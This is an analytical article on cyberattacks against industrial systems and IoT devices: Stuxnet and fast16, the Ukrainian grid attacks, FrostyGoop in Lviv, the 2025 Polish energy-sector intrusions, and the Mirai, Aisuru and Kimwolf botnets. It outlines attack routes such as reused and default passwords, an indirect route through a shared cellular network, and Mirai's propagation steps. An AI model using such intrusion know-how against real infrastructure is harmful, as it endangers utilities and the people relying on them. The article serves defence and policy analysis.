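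Stuxnet damaged no equipment on nearly all of these machines, because it changed a controller's program only if it found the configuration it targeted. The count of 100,000 infections therefore shows how far ordinary business contacts reach, but is a poor measure of harm. It also shows how little control the attackers had over the code. They could not remove it from controllers it had already infected, and in August 2010 Iran cut off the servers they had used to monitor and update it.

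### The thousand centrifuges

The usual figure for Stuxnet's damage is about 1,000 centrifuges. University College Cork's *The Story of the Secret Cyber Attack on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025) states as fact that Stuxnet destroyed more than that. The figure comes from Albright and colleagues, who used IAEA inspection reports to find that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They only inferred that these had broken.

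The timing is consistent with Stuxnet having damaged the centrifuges. In June 2009, when the attackers released the new version, 12 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant were enriching uranium. By November, only six were. The number of centrifuges lost also looks unusual. Officials close to the IAEA put normal breakage at up to 10% a year, or about 870 of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak. Iran seems to have lost more than that within a few months.

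No one outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant had the frequency converters the code targeted, and they considered whether a badly made batch of centrifuges could explain the failures instead. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, but questions remained. President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems, but only for "a limited number" of centrifuges.

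Even if Stuxnet broke all 1,000 centrifuges, it may not have set Iran's program back much. Enriched uranium output rose during the months when the centrifuges were failing, although it stayed well below what the machines were designed to produce. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The stockpile might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but a large setback ought to be easier to see.

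Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She judges the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed, and thinks that in hindsight it may even have benefited Iran on balance. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *Security Studies* (2013) that turning access into a working weapon was so complex that mainly a strong state could attempt it, and that the gain was marginal. Many commentators had taken Stuxnet as proof that the internet lets weak countries threaten strong ones, but Lindsay thinks it suggests the opposite. The Cato Institute quotes his verdict that Stuxnet "at best" slowed enrichment temporarily.

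Langner agrees that the physical damage was limited but thinks the attackers wanted it that way. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so destroying every running machine at once would not have stopped the program. Frustrating its engineers with breakdowns they couldn't explain might slow it just as much. He estimates a delay of two years, which is hard to reconcile with the rising output. He is probably right about the intention, since the code was visibly designed to do limited damage, but the skeptics have the better case about the result.

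### fast16

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne disclosed fast16, a second piece of sabotage software from the same period. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it has components from 2005 and tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software. It did not interfere with any machinery. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the targeted programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes, explosions and the behavior of materials under stress.

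fast16 altered the simulation program as an infected computer loaded it. It left most work alone, but when someone simulated a high-explosive detonation, it lowered the pressure values in the output once the simulated material became denser than uranium can get without the shock of an implosion. Symantec concludes from this that the target was nuclear weapons research. David Albright, who co-wrote the centrifuge estimate, told Zetter Zero Day that the evidence points to Iran, though he couldn't rule out North Korea or Syria.

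The software also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who distrusted a result and repeated the run on another machine would have got the same wrong answer. But unlike the later Stuxnet, it was built to stay inside that network, which may help explain why it remained obscure for so long. Its name appeared in 2017 in a leaked US National Security Agency tool, and a SentinelOne researcher found a sample in 2019. He and a colleague failed for years to work out its purpose, then did so with the help of AI.

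Stuxnet showed normal readings while the machines were malfunctioning. According to Zetter Zero Day, fast16 showed engineers failed tests when the design might have been sound, so that they wasted time fixing a problem that didn't exist. Symantec is less sure what the engineers saw, because the false values could also have made a failed design look successful or produced results that an expert would find odd. Somebody may have noticed, since the attackers added support for an older release of the simulation software after covering a newer one, as though the engineers had gone back to the old release in search of better results. Nobody has shown how much delay fast16 caused or how it first got in.

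The sequence of releases also suggests that the attackers kept learning which version their targets were using. If so, information was leaving the research network as well as entering it. Zetter Zero Day describes both fast16 and Stuxnet as attacks on hard-to-reach, air-gapped environments.

### What an air gap buys

Isolation did make the attack much harder. The attackers could not count on steering it from outside, so they had to build everything it needed into the malware in advance, including instructions for when to start and stop. That is a large part of why they needed such exact knowledge of the plant. They also needed people to carry the code, knowingly or not, and Albright and colleagues think the last stage of its journey could have taken months. Someone who finds an exposed pump controller on Shodan faces none of these obstacles. Very few organizations could have mounted the attack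 on Natanz, and an air gap keeps out nearly everyone else.

Once Stuxnet was inside, the controllers did little to stop it. It spread through flaws in Windows, but on the controllers it relied on legitimate features. In Langner's words, "the worst vulnerabilities are not bugs, they are features." This is the insecure-by-design problem again, and an air gap makes it easier to keep intruders away from such controllers but doesn't guarantee it. Checking what comes in also offers limited protection, since antivirus companies had a copy of the first Stuxnet version in 2007 and took about six years to recognize it.

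Stuxnet is weak evidence that industry brought its troubles on itself by connecting everything, though it is often cited for that, because the target was isolated and the attack still got in. It is much stronger evidence that a system can be connected without a network link. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, a configuration file on a USB stick is a data item that outsiders can write, so it belongs to the attack surface even when the controller has no network port. So does the laptop of a contractor who services the pump on Monday and a cement plant on Tuesday. A utility that removes its cellular modems still needs maintenance, and each visit briefly connects the pump to every network the laptop has been on.

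## Attacks on power systems through their own remote controls

Stuxnet's developers needed expert knowledge of centrifuges to break them through their controllers. Cutting off a town's electricity can take much less expertise, because the electricity company has already built a system that can switch the power off remotely.

Electricity reaches a town through substations, which lower the voltage in steps and contain circuit breakers, large switches that can interrupt the current. A breaker opens automatically when a protection relay detects a fault such as a short circuit. Staff also open breakers, for example to let a crew repair a line safely. Many substations are unstaffed, so operators open and close the breakers from a control room with SCADA software. An intruder who gets control of an operator's screen can also open and close them.

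Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, call the remote opening of breakers a feature rather than a vulnerability. Both men helped investigate the first attack of this kind. In their view, the problem was that an intruder had access to the feature and the operators could neither detect the takeover nor stop it. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial security company that found that 64% of patches for industrial control systems don't eliminate the risk, because the component was insecure by design. Dragos has an interest in this finding because it sells the kind of monitoring that Lee and Conway recommend, but the finding is consistent with what Wetzels and colleagues found.

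### Ukraine, December 2015

On December 23, 2015, intruders attacked three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The fullest public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center. It describes these as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages.

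The operation began that spring with emails to office staff that appeared to come from a trusted source and had Word or Excel files attached. Opening a file brought up a prompt to enable macros, which are small programs inside a document. Anyone who enabled them installed BlackEnergy 3, malware that let the intruders communicate with the computer. The intruders used existing functions, and E-ISAC found no sign that they exploited a software flaw at this stage or later.

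The attackers spent more than six months in the companies' networks. They stole passwords, apparently by recording keystrokes. They probably soon stopped relying on the malware, since logging in as real employees attracted less attention. They used the stolen accounts to enter the control networks through a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted connection that staff also used to reach those networks. The VPN appears to have asked only for a password, without a second factor such as a code from a token. Nobody seems to have been monitoring the control networks for unusual activity.

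The intruders then had to learn how to operate the grid, which meant studying three systems because each company used different control software. They also wrote malicious firmware for the converters that pass commands from the control network to the serial equipment in substations. E-ISAC has high confidence that they tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment. At one or more of the companies, they reprogrammed the backup power supply so that the company's own buildings would also lose power.

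That afternoon the attackers took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened the breakers with the on-screen controls. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations. E-ISAC counts at least 27 across all three companies but says the true number is probably higher, and Lee and Conway put it above 50.

The attackers also tried to keep the power off. In a step E-ISAC calls "blowing the bridges," they loaded the malicious firmware onto the converters so that operators who regained their workstations still couldn't close the breakers remotely. A program called KillDisk wiped workstations and servers. Thousands of automated phone calls blocked one company's call center. E-ISAC first interpreted the calls as an attempt to hide the extent of the outage from operators and later, more plausibly, as a way to frustrate customers.

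Some early reports blamed BlackEnergy 3 or KillDisk for the blackout. E-ISAC says neither could have caused it, because BlackEnergy only provided access and KillDisk only delayed the recovery. The attackers caused the outage by operating the control system themselves. So a company that searched its computers for those two programs and found neither would have learned little about whether it was vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

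Staff switched to manual operation and restored power within about six hours, or three at Kyivoblenergo. Lee and Conway credit the recovery to operators who still knew how to run the grid by hand, as they did after a lightning strike. They warn against treating the quick recovery as a success for computer security, because the companies went without automation for almost a year. E-ISAC rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and reached a very small share of the country's customers, though the three companies probably considered it more serious.

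### Software that operates the breakers

In December 2016, part of Kyiv lost power for an hour. The security company ESET found malware that was most probably involved and named it Industroyer (Dragos calls it CRASHOVERRIDE). Industroyer could send switching commands directly to substation equipment, without anyone working the operators' screens by hand as the attackers had in 2015. According to Lee and Conway, work that had taken 20 people 45 minutes now took 45 seconds, and the attackers could repeat it at any transmission substation in the world that had the same equipment. The malware also supported protocols that it didn't need in Kyiv, which suggests that its developers had other targets in mind.

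Even so, the outage was shorter than in 2015. Faster switching lets a small team attack more places at once, but how long the breakers stay open depends on how fast staff can close them.

ESET and others attribute these attacks to Sandworm, a group that US indictments link to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In April 2022, two months into Russia's full-scale invasion, Sandworm tried again with Industroyer2, a new version of the 2016 malware. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US program for protecting industrial systems, describes the attack as an attempt to black out part of Ukraine through a regional energy provider. Ukraine's computer emergency team stopped it, according to ESET's *DynoWiper update*. Netresec's *Industroyer2 IEC-104 Analysis* notes that Industroyer2 supported only one industrial protocol, while the 2016 malware supported at least three.

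Sandworm did cause an outage that October, with even less malware. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group got into the machine that hosted a Ukrainian utility's SCADA software, then ran a list of commands using a program that came with that software. Investigators at the security company Mandiant could not recover the commands but believe they told substations to open their breakers. The software was an old version that its maker no longer supported. The feature the attackers used is off by default in versions since 2014.

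Proska and colleagues estimate that Sandworm may have developed this attack in as little as two months. They see a trend since 2015 and 2016. Each attack in those years combined several kinds of sabotage, including wiping control computers and disabling a protection relay, while the attacks of 2022 concentrated on sending the commands. They think this reflects the faster pace of war, and that lighter tools are quicker to prepare and harder to detect. Defenders who look for malicious files may miss an attacker who uses the control system's own files.

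The October outage coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes, some of them on the utility's city. The attackers may have had the tool ready up to three weeks earlier and waited, but Mandiant lacked the evidence to say whether anyone had coordinated the hack with the strikes. It is also hard to say how much harm the hack added to what the missiles did. Two days after the outage, the group wiped computers in the utility's office network but not the SCADA machine, though wiping it would have helped cover their tracks. Mandiant suspects that different teams were working with little coordination.

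### No heat in Lviv

In January 2024, attackers cut the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv. Repairs took almost two days, and residents endured sub-zero temperatures, according to Dragos. A district heating company pipes hot water to Lviv's buildings from a central source.

Dragos believes the attackers used FrostyGoop, which it describes in its *FrostyGoop Intel Brief* (2024). FrostyGoop was the ninth known piece of malware made specifically for industrial control systems and the first to disrupt a physical process by sending Modbus commands over a network. The commands went to the company's heating controllers, which then produced inaccurate measurements and malfunctioned. Modbus doesn't check who sent a command. The attackers may have got in through a flaw in an internet-facing router. Dragos explains that the company hadn't properly separated the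 router, its management servers and the controllers, so there was little to stop the attackers once they were in.

Industroyer's protocols are useful mainly for attacking power grids, while plants in every industry use Modbus. The heating outage also lasted much longer than the blackouts of 2015 and 2016. This may be because staff can see whether a breaker is open or closed, but they have to diagnose a heating system with false readings before they can fix it.

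Lee and Conway worry most about tools that work at many sites. Sites used to differ so much that attackers had to prepare for each one separately, but owners have standardized their equipment for good operational reasons. PIPEDREAM, a toolkit that investigators found in 2022 before anyone had used it, could disrupt equipment in almost any kind of plant.

### Thirty wind and solar farms in Poland

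On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a large combined heat and power (CHP) plant, and a manufacturing company that seems to have been a target of opportunity. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, investigated. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later, compares the attacks to arson because the intruders wanted only to destroy and made no ransom demand.

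A wind farm feeds the grid through its own unstaffed substation. A remote terminal unit (RTU) there sends measurements to the regional grid operator and receives the operator's commands. At every affected farm, one device served as both the firewall and the VPN for remote maintenance. The VPN was reachable from the internet, and some accounts could log in with only a password. The intruders erased the logs, so CERT Polska couldn't establish exactly how they got in. In the past, some of the devices had serious known flaws, in some cases for long periods. Companies in the industry also commonly use the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have given the intruders access to several farms.

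Behind the firewall, many devices still had default credentials. The intruders loaded corrupted firmware onto one make of RTU, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on another. They reset the serial converters, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable network addresses. Some of the RTUs could check the digital signature on new firmware, but the check had to be switched on, and nobody had done so. The intruders also wiped the data on operators' computers where the administrator account had the installer's usual password, but they failed to guess other passwords and left those computers undamaged.

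The grid operators lost contact with the farms and control over them, but the farms kept generating electricity, much as the water pump's PLC keeps running its own loop when the radio link breaks. CERT Polska thinks the intruders had enough access to disrupt generation too, but it reports that losing even all 30 farms would not have destabilized the national grid at the time.

Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* calls this the first major coordinated attack on many small energy sites. Such sites run on tight budgets, depend on remote maintenance and are often too small for security regulations to cover. Because many have the same configuration, a method that works at one is likely to work at the next. CERT Polska found signs of such repetition. The intruders had at least partly automated the damage and went through each network's devices in order of address.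 Dragos warns that attackers with the same access could cause outages if they learned more about individual sites or got into more of them at once.

Intruders were in the office network of the large CHP plant, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, as early as March 2025. They stole its database of user accounts and took an interest in computers with "scada" in their names. On December 29 they sent DynoWiper, a program that overwrites files, across the network. The antivirus software didn't recognize it, but the plant also had endpoint protection, which monitors what programs do on each computer. The endpoint software raised an alarm when DynoWiper started to alter decoy files it had planted, and halted the program on more than 100 machines. A modified version failed the same day, although the intruders overwrote some server disks by another method.

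At the manufacturing company, the intruders used a different wiper, and CERT Polska thinks an AI model probably wrote most of it. One function contains nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The wiper also overwrites files by a method that looks like a shortcut but is much slower than overwriting them completely.

Officials disagree about how close Poland came to a blackout. The prime minister said the system was never at risk. A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to cutting off almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska's reassurance about the grid covers only the wind and solar farms, so it doesn't rule out a local outage if the large CHP plant had failed. But the minister's figure is close to the number of that plant's heating customers, and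 may count the people who depend on the plant rather than those expected to lose electricity.

### The second heat and power plant

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, showed that the attackers had interrupted the combined production of heat and electricity at a smaller CHP plant that supplies heat to 50,000 residents. For several months before that, the public record had suggested that they hadn't stopped any energy production. The steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use stopped at about 7 a.m. on the day of the other attacks. Staff got the plant running again soon enough that no customer lost heat or power.

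The plant reported the stoppage for information only, because contractors were doing maintenance at the time and it assumed that one of them had made a mistake. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because of what else had happened that day. Confirming that it was an attack and tracing the attackers' route took more than three months. In Ukraine, the SANS analysts had at first doubted that there had been an attack, because companies with reliability problems often blame hackers.

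The commands had come from a PLC with a built-in cellular modem. Investigators first supposed that someone had put it on the public internet, but scan records ruled that out. The PLC was on a private network within the mobile carrier's system, which the regional grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. The intruders had reached it by an indirect route:

1. They entered a wind farm through its firewall.
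2. From there they got into the farm's cellular router, which was connected to the private network.
3. They searched the private network and found the CHP plant's PLC, which still had its default credentials.
4. They used the PLC as a gateway into the plant's control network.

The wind farm and the CHP plant had no direct relationship beyond sharing a private network. Both needed to communicate with the grid operator, but the network let any device contact any other. CERT Polska surveyed organizations that use such networks and found that this misconfiguration was common in Poland, and it believes other countries have it too.

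This complicates Forescout's advice to move cellular modems to a private network. A private network keeps out anyone scanning the internet, but unless it blocks connections between its members, an attacker who compromises the weakest one can try to reach the rest. CERT Polska advises blocking those connections, and trusting a private network no more than the internet if the plant can't control or check its security. The PLC was part of the plant's attack surface, but no count of exposed controllers would have included it because it wasn't on the public internet.

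The intruders explored the plant's network for a week. They failed to log in to its firewall, but on Christmas Day they connected to three of its controllers. On December 29 they began work at about 5:30 a.m. They used a standard function to put controllers in stop mode, then set passwords that prevented staff from restarting them or changing their programs. The recovery started at about 7:30, more than two and a half hours before the intruders left. Staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded saved copies of the programs. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs.

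Before leaving, the intruders damaged the gateway PLC so badly that a forensic laboratory recovered nothing from it. They also did a factory reset on the wind farm's router, but its outdated software kept the event log. According to The Record, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because the log survived.

### Which Russian agency

Few dispute that Russia was behind the Polish attacks, but investigators disagree about which agency was responsible. In January CERT Polska reported that the servers and routers the intruders had used largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Dragonfly. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks*, an entry in a public catalog of hacking campaigns, lists this group under the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. ESET attributed DynoWiper to the GRU's Sandworm with medium confidence. Dragos, which helped respond to the attack, attributed it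 with moderate confidence to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm.

The investigators used different evidence. CERT Polska examined the intruders' connections, while ESET compared the wiper and the way it spread with Sandworm's earlier work, including an attack in Ukraine a month before. CERT Polska also saw a resemblance to Sandworm's tools but thought it too general to prove anything. ESET attributes only the wiping to Sandworm. It says another group may have broken in first and handed over its access, as one did for Sandworm in Ukraine in 2025, in which case both investigators could be right.

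In July 2026 the UK and the EU member states formally attributed the attack to the FSB's Centre 16. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* and the EU statement *Cyber / Russia*, published by the EEAS, present no technical evidence, which is usual in such announcements. They strengthen the case that the FSB was responsible, since governments can draw on intelligence that companies don't have, but they don't explain ESET's observations. CERT Polska's August report does not attribute the attack on the second CHP plant, although the intruders came through one of the same wind farms and damaged equipment in the same way.

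The attackers' identity affects how one should judge their skill. If Sandworm was responsible, a group with ten years of practice failed to cut anyone's power. If it was Static Tundra, this was the group's first publicly known act of destruction, and a second Russian agency had moved from studying energy companies to sabotaging them.

### Ten years of advice

In 2016 E-ISAC published a long list of recommendations based on the Ukrainian attack. Much of it is ordinary good practice, and the Polish sites followed only some of it.

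| E-ISAC's advice in 2016 | Poland in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Require a second factor for remote access | None on the VPN accounts at the wind and solar farms, or on those the intruders used at the large CHP plant |
| Separate networks from each other | Farms often had separate networks, but the intruders controlled the firewall between them |
| Turn off remote management of field devices when nobody needs it | Web interfaces on RTUs and converters were on, and intruders could reach them from the firewall |
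| Collect logs in a central place | Resets erased many of the logs, and CERT Polska repeated the advice for cellular gateways |
| Keep safe copies of controller programs | The smaller CHP plant had backups and used them |

E-ISAC also warned that the next attackers might come in through a trusted third party's VPN connections. This comes close to describing the wind farm's role, although the CHP plant's operators had never decided to trust the wind farm.

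Default passwords were a bigger problem in Poland than in Ukraine, where the intruders had stolen real ones. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, which gives the US cybersecurity agency CISA's lessons from the attack, says the problem isn't limited to particular manufacturers. CISA wants owners to make the companies that install their equipment change the passwords. At many of these sites, an installer had probably set up the devices and left, and the owner may never have had a reason to log in.

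Several decisions limited the harm in Poland, though the evidence for them varies. Grid operators there typically require farms to communicate with them over a serial link that carries only an industrial protocol. CERT Polska says this makes it harder to reach the operator's own network through a farm. That is plausible, but neither of its reports describes such an attempt, so the link may never have been tested. The wind farm's router met the serial-link requirement, but no rule covered the router's administrative interface, which was connected to the network that the intruders controlled.

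The evidence for endpoint protection is more direct, because it stopped the DynoWiper malware after it had started running at the large CHP plant. ESET made the protection software and has an interest in saying so, but CERT Polska reports the same. The protection saved data at the plant, but it is unclear whether it also prevented a loss of heating, because DynoWiper attacked only ordinary Windows computers and had no functions for industrial equipment.

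The staff at the smaller CHP plant kept the heat on while the intruders were still in the network, much as Ukrainian operators had restored power by hand ten years earlier. The staff had working backups, and their controllers still accepted a factory reset. The intruders in Poland could perhaps have done more damage to the turbine's controllers, since they ruined the gateway PLC beyond repair, as the 2015 attackers had done to the Ukrainian converters.

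## Mirai and the combined power of many weak devices

In September 2016, attackers used Mirai, a botnet of cameras, video recorders and home routers, to knock a well-known website offline for nearly four days. By contrast, the attackers in Ukraine and Poland wanted particular machines, such as the breakers that supply a town, and would have had little use for a home security camera.

Mirai depended on the combined traffic of a whole botnet reaching the target, because one camera can send perhaps a few megabits (million bits) of data per second, or Mbps. The attacker doesn't care which cameras are in the botnet or what they film, and so needs only a simple method that works on many devices, not the expert knowledge that went into Stuxnet.

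### How Mirai spread

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed the botnet's first seven months. It spread in five steps:

1. An infected device sent short probes to random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins.
2. When one answered, the infected device tried ten user names and passwords, picked at random from a list of 62 default pairs.
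3. If a pair worked, it reported the address and the password to a server that the operators ran.
4. A separate program logged in and installed the version of Mirai that suited the device's processor.
5. The newly infected device began scanning too, while it waited for an order to attack.

Restarting a device removed Mirai. But unless the owner also changed the password, the next probe could let it back in.

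Mirai's first scan came from a single server on August 1, 2016. Within 20 hours it had infected 64,500 devices, and at first the number of infections doubled about every 75 minutes. Older worms spread faster, with Code Red doubling every 37 minutes and Blaster every nine. Mirai was slower perhaps because the devices were weak or because guessing passwords often fails. The botnet held 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September and peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, after a variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers. By late February 2017 it was down to about 100,000.

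The researchers could follow all this because Mirai scanned indiscriminately. They monitored a network telescope, a set of 4.7 million internet addresses that only receives traffic, and Mirai's probes had a numerical quirk that other scanners almost never produced. They recorded such probes from 55.4 million addresses, about 90 times the peak number of infected devices. Home devices change addresses so often that the researchers had to count the devices scanning at the start of each hour instead. They also collected 1,028 samples of the malware from decoys and a public repository, and recorded the operators' commands with a program that posed as an infected device. Companies that had defended the victims supplied lists of attacking addresses.

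Identifying the devices was harder, partly because Mirai shut off some of the services that reveal a device's model. The researchers identified the device in 31.5% of the responses that Censys had collected. Most of the identified devices were security cameras, video recorders and routers, and the manufacturers with the most infected devices were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. Most infected devices scanned at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second, compared with 1.5 million for SQL Slammer, a worm that infected ordinary servers in 2003. The estimate is a lower bound, but it suggests that each device could do little on its own.

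### Krebs, OVH and Dyn

Mirai knocked KrebsOnSecurity offline, a website where the journalist Brian Krebs writes about cybercrime. On September 21, 2016, the site received 623 gigabits (billion bits) per second, 35 times the average of the attacks on it since 2012. In a sample of the attacking addresses, 96% matched devices that researchers had seen performing Mirai scans. If all 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices took part, each sent only two or three megabits (million bits) per second. Akamai stopped protecting the site, and Krebs moved it to Google's Project Shield.

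A few days earlier, Mirai had attacked servers for the video game Minecraft at the French hosting company OVH. *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, a retrospective by Bursztein, a co-author of the study, gives OVH's own figures of 1 terabit (trillion bits) per second from 145,000 devices, or about 7 megabits per second per device. That is well above the per-device estimate for the Krebs attack, and Bursztein notes that the total was much higher than in the attacks his team observed.

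The attack on Dyn on October 21 had the widest effects. Dyn ran name servers, which translate a website's name into the address a browser needs. When they failed, people couldn't reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter, although the attack had not targeted those companies' own machines. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the Dyn addresses under attack all belonged to name servers for Sony's PlayStation, and that the same botnet was attacking other gaming services that day. They conclude that the attacker was probably targeting gaming companies, and that the other websites went down because they happened to use Dyn too.

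According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), Mirai's creators attacked Minecraft servers mainly to make the owners buy protection from a company they controlled, and rented out part of the botnet on the side. In January 2017, Krebs identified two of them as Paras Jha, a Rutgers University student, and Josiah White. Both pleaded guilty, and the US Justice Department unsealed the pleas that December.

### After the code became public

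On September 30, 2016, Mirai's author posted its source code on a hacking forum. By the following February, Antonakakis and colleagues could distinguish 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, though some may have had the same operator. The attack on Dyn, three weeks after the release, came from one of the new groups. That group became the largest by the researchers' measure without any visible change to the code, so copying the published code was evidently enough to build it.

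Most of the copies stayed small, however. Publishing the code let more people attack, but it didn't create more cameras with default passwords, so the operators competed for the same devices. Mirai deleted rival malware from the ones it infected. Some operators also attacked each other. Of the 484 control-server addresses in the study, 47 were targets of Mirai attacks.

Bursztein reports that Daniel Kaye, who operated one of the copycat botnets, admitted taking $10,000 from a Liberian internet company to attack its competitor Lonestar Cell. In November 2016, Kaye's variant also accidentally knocked out about 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers in Germany. He was trying to add them to his botnet, but a faulty infection attempt disabled them. Deutsche Telekom could repair the routers fairly quickly because, unlike most devices Mirai targeted, they had automatic updates.

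### From cameras to television boxes

Aisuru, a botnet that emerged in late 2024, is built on Mirai's code. In October 2025, KrebsOnSecurity estimated its size at about 300,000 devices, mostly routers, cameras and video recorders. Its operators scanned for outdated software as well as factory settings, and one of them had reportedly broken into the server that the router maker Totolink used to distribute updates. Its attacks grew from about 6 Tbps in May 2025 to 29.6 Tbps in October.

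Aisuru also benefited from law enforcement action against a rival botnet, Rapper Bot. In August 2025 US authorities charged Rapper Bot's alleged operator and seized its control servers, but the devices it had infected were still vulnerable. Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that the remaining botnets divided up these devices, and that even a cleaned device usually gets infected again within minutes of going back online.

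Mirai could infect only devices reachable from the internet. Most home devices are behind a router that blocks unsolicited connections. Kimwolf, a botnet that grew very quickly in late 2025, got around the router by using residential proxy networks. These networks rent out home internet connections so a customer's traffic appears to come from a household. Companies use them to check how their advertisements appear in different places, and criminals use them to hide. The networks need software running inside each home. Some people install it for payment, but it often comes hidden in a phone app or already installed on a cheap Android television box.

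*A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, a report by Synthient, a company that tracks these networks, describes how Kimwolf's operators sent traffic through the proxy software to contact devices inside the home. Proxy companies are supposed to block such requests, but several had left gaps. Many television boxes had also shipped with a diagnostic feature switched on that accepts commands without a password. Like the pump controller, these boxes, which cost as little as $40, were insecure by design.

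KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes a guest who joins a friend's Wi-Fi with a phone that has one of these apps. By the end of the visit, the friend's television box and digital photo frame could be part of the botnet. Neither device was exposed to the internet, so a Shodan search would have missed both. Companies have the same problem. Riley Kilmer, whose company Spur identifies proxy traffic, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that an intruder who knows of an infected device in a company's network can use it as a foothold there.

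Synthient saw about 12 million Kimwolf addresses a week but believes the botnet had well over two million devices, or about six addresses per device. The Chinese security company XLab estimated at least 1.8 million devices, and Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* gives a range of one to four million for Aisuru and Kimwolf together. It is also unclear how separate the two were. Synthient calls Kimwolf the Android variant of Aisuru, while KrebsOnSecurity wrote in January 2026 that a different group appeared to run Kimwolf and that people had probably blamed Aisuru for some of Kimwolf's attacks.

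The operators sold DDoS attacks as well as access to the hijacked connections, which went for $1,400 a month with unlimited traffic. An owner might notice only that the internet was slow. In January 2026 an employee of a small internet provider complained on the NANOG (2026) mailing list for network engineers that customers wouldn't unplug infected boxes even when told the boxes were using up their connection. The customers pointed out that they had bought the box at Walmart, or suspected the provider of trying to sell them cable television.

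Kimwolf was hard to destroy while its route into homes stayed open. After one attempt to take down its control servers, it grew back from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. It had found most of them through a single proxy company, IPIDEA, which closed the route in late December 2025 after a warning from Synthient. Closing it did more than asking two million households to replace their television boxes could have done, but other botnets soon copied Kimwolf's method.

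### Fifty times the traffic

Cloudflare, which protects websites from DDoS attacks, reported a record 31.4 Tbps attack lasting 35 seconds in its *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. Security Affairs' *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* dates it to November, while TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* dates it to late December. November is more likely, because TechRadar seems to have merged the attack with a separate December campaign that reached 24 Tbps, which CyberInsider's *Cloudflare mitigates record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack in Q4 2025* describes.

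The record was about 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs:

31.4 Tbps ÷ 0.623 Tbps ≈ 50

Divided among two million devices, it comes to a modest amount for each:

31.4 Tbps ÷ 2,000,000 ≈ 16 Mbps

If about 250,000 devices attacked Krebs, each sent roughly 2.5 Mbps. On these figures, the botnet grew eightfold and the traffic per device about sixfold, plausibly because home connections have become faster. Both multiples are rough because nobody knows how many devices took part in either attack. If the later attack used one to four million devices, each sent between 8 and 31 Mbps.

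Attackers can also combine fewer but more powerful machines. ITPro's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (2026) reports a claim by the German security company Link11 that a few thousand hijacked cloud servers can easily outdo a botnet of millions of home devices. That depends on the servers' connection speed, since matching the record would take about 3,000 machines at 10 Gbps each but more than 31,000 at 1 Gbps.

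Most targets require far less. Cloudflare (2026) gives rough thresholds in its report on the first half of the year, which the figure of 16 Mbps converts into numbers of devices:

| Size of attack | What it can do | Devices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbps | overwhelm a server or website | 7 |
| 100 Gbps | knock most unprotected data centers offline | about 6,000 |
| 1 Tbps | strain even major internet infrastructure | about 63,000 |

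### Why the damage did not grow fifty times

The harm from a flood of traffic doesn't rise in proportion to its size. If 100 Mbps is enough to take a small website offline, fifty times as much has the same result. A network with enough spare capacity keeps working, and its customers may notice nothing. A bigger botnet can attack more targets at once. Against a single target, the extra size helps the attacker only if the target could withstand the smaller botnet but not the bigger one, and the largest defenders can withstand both.

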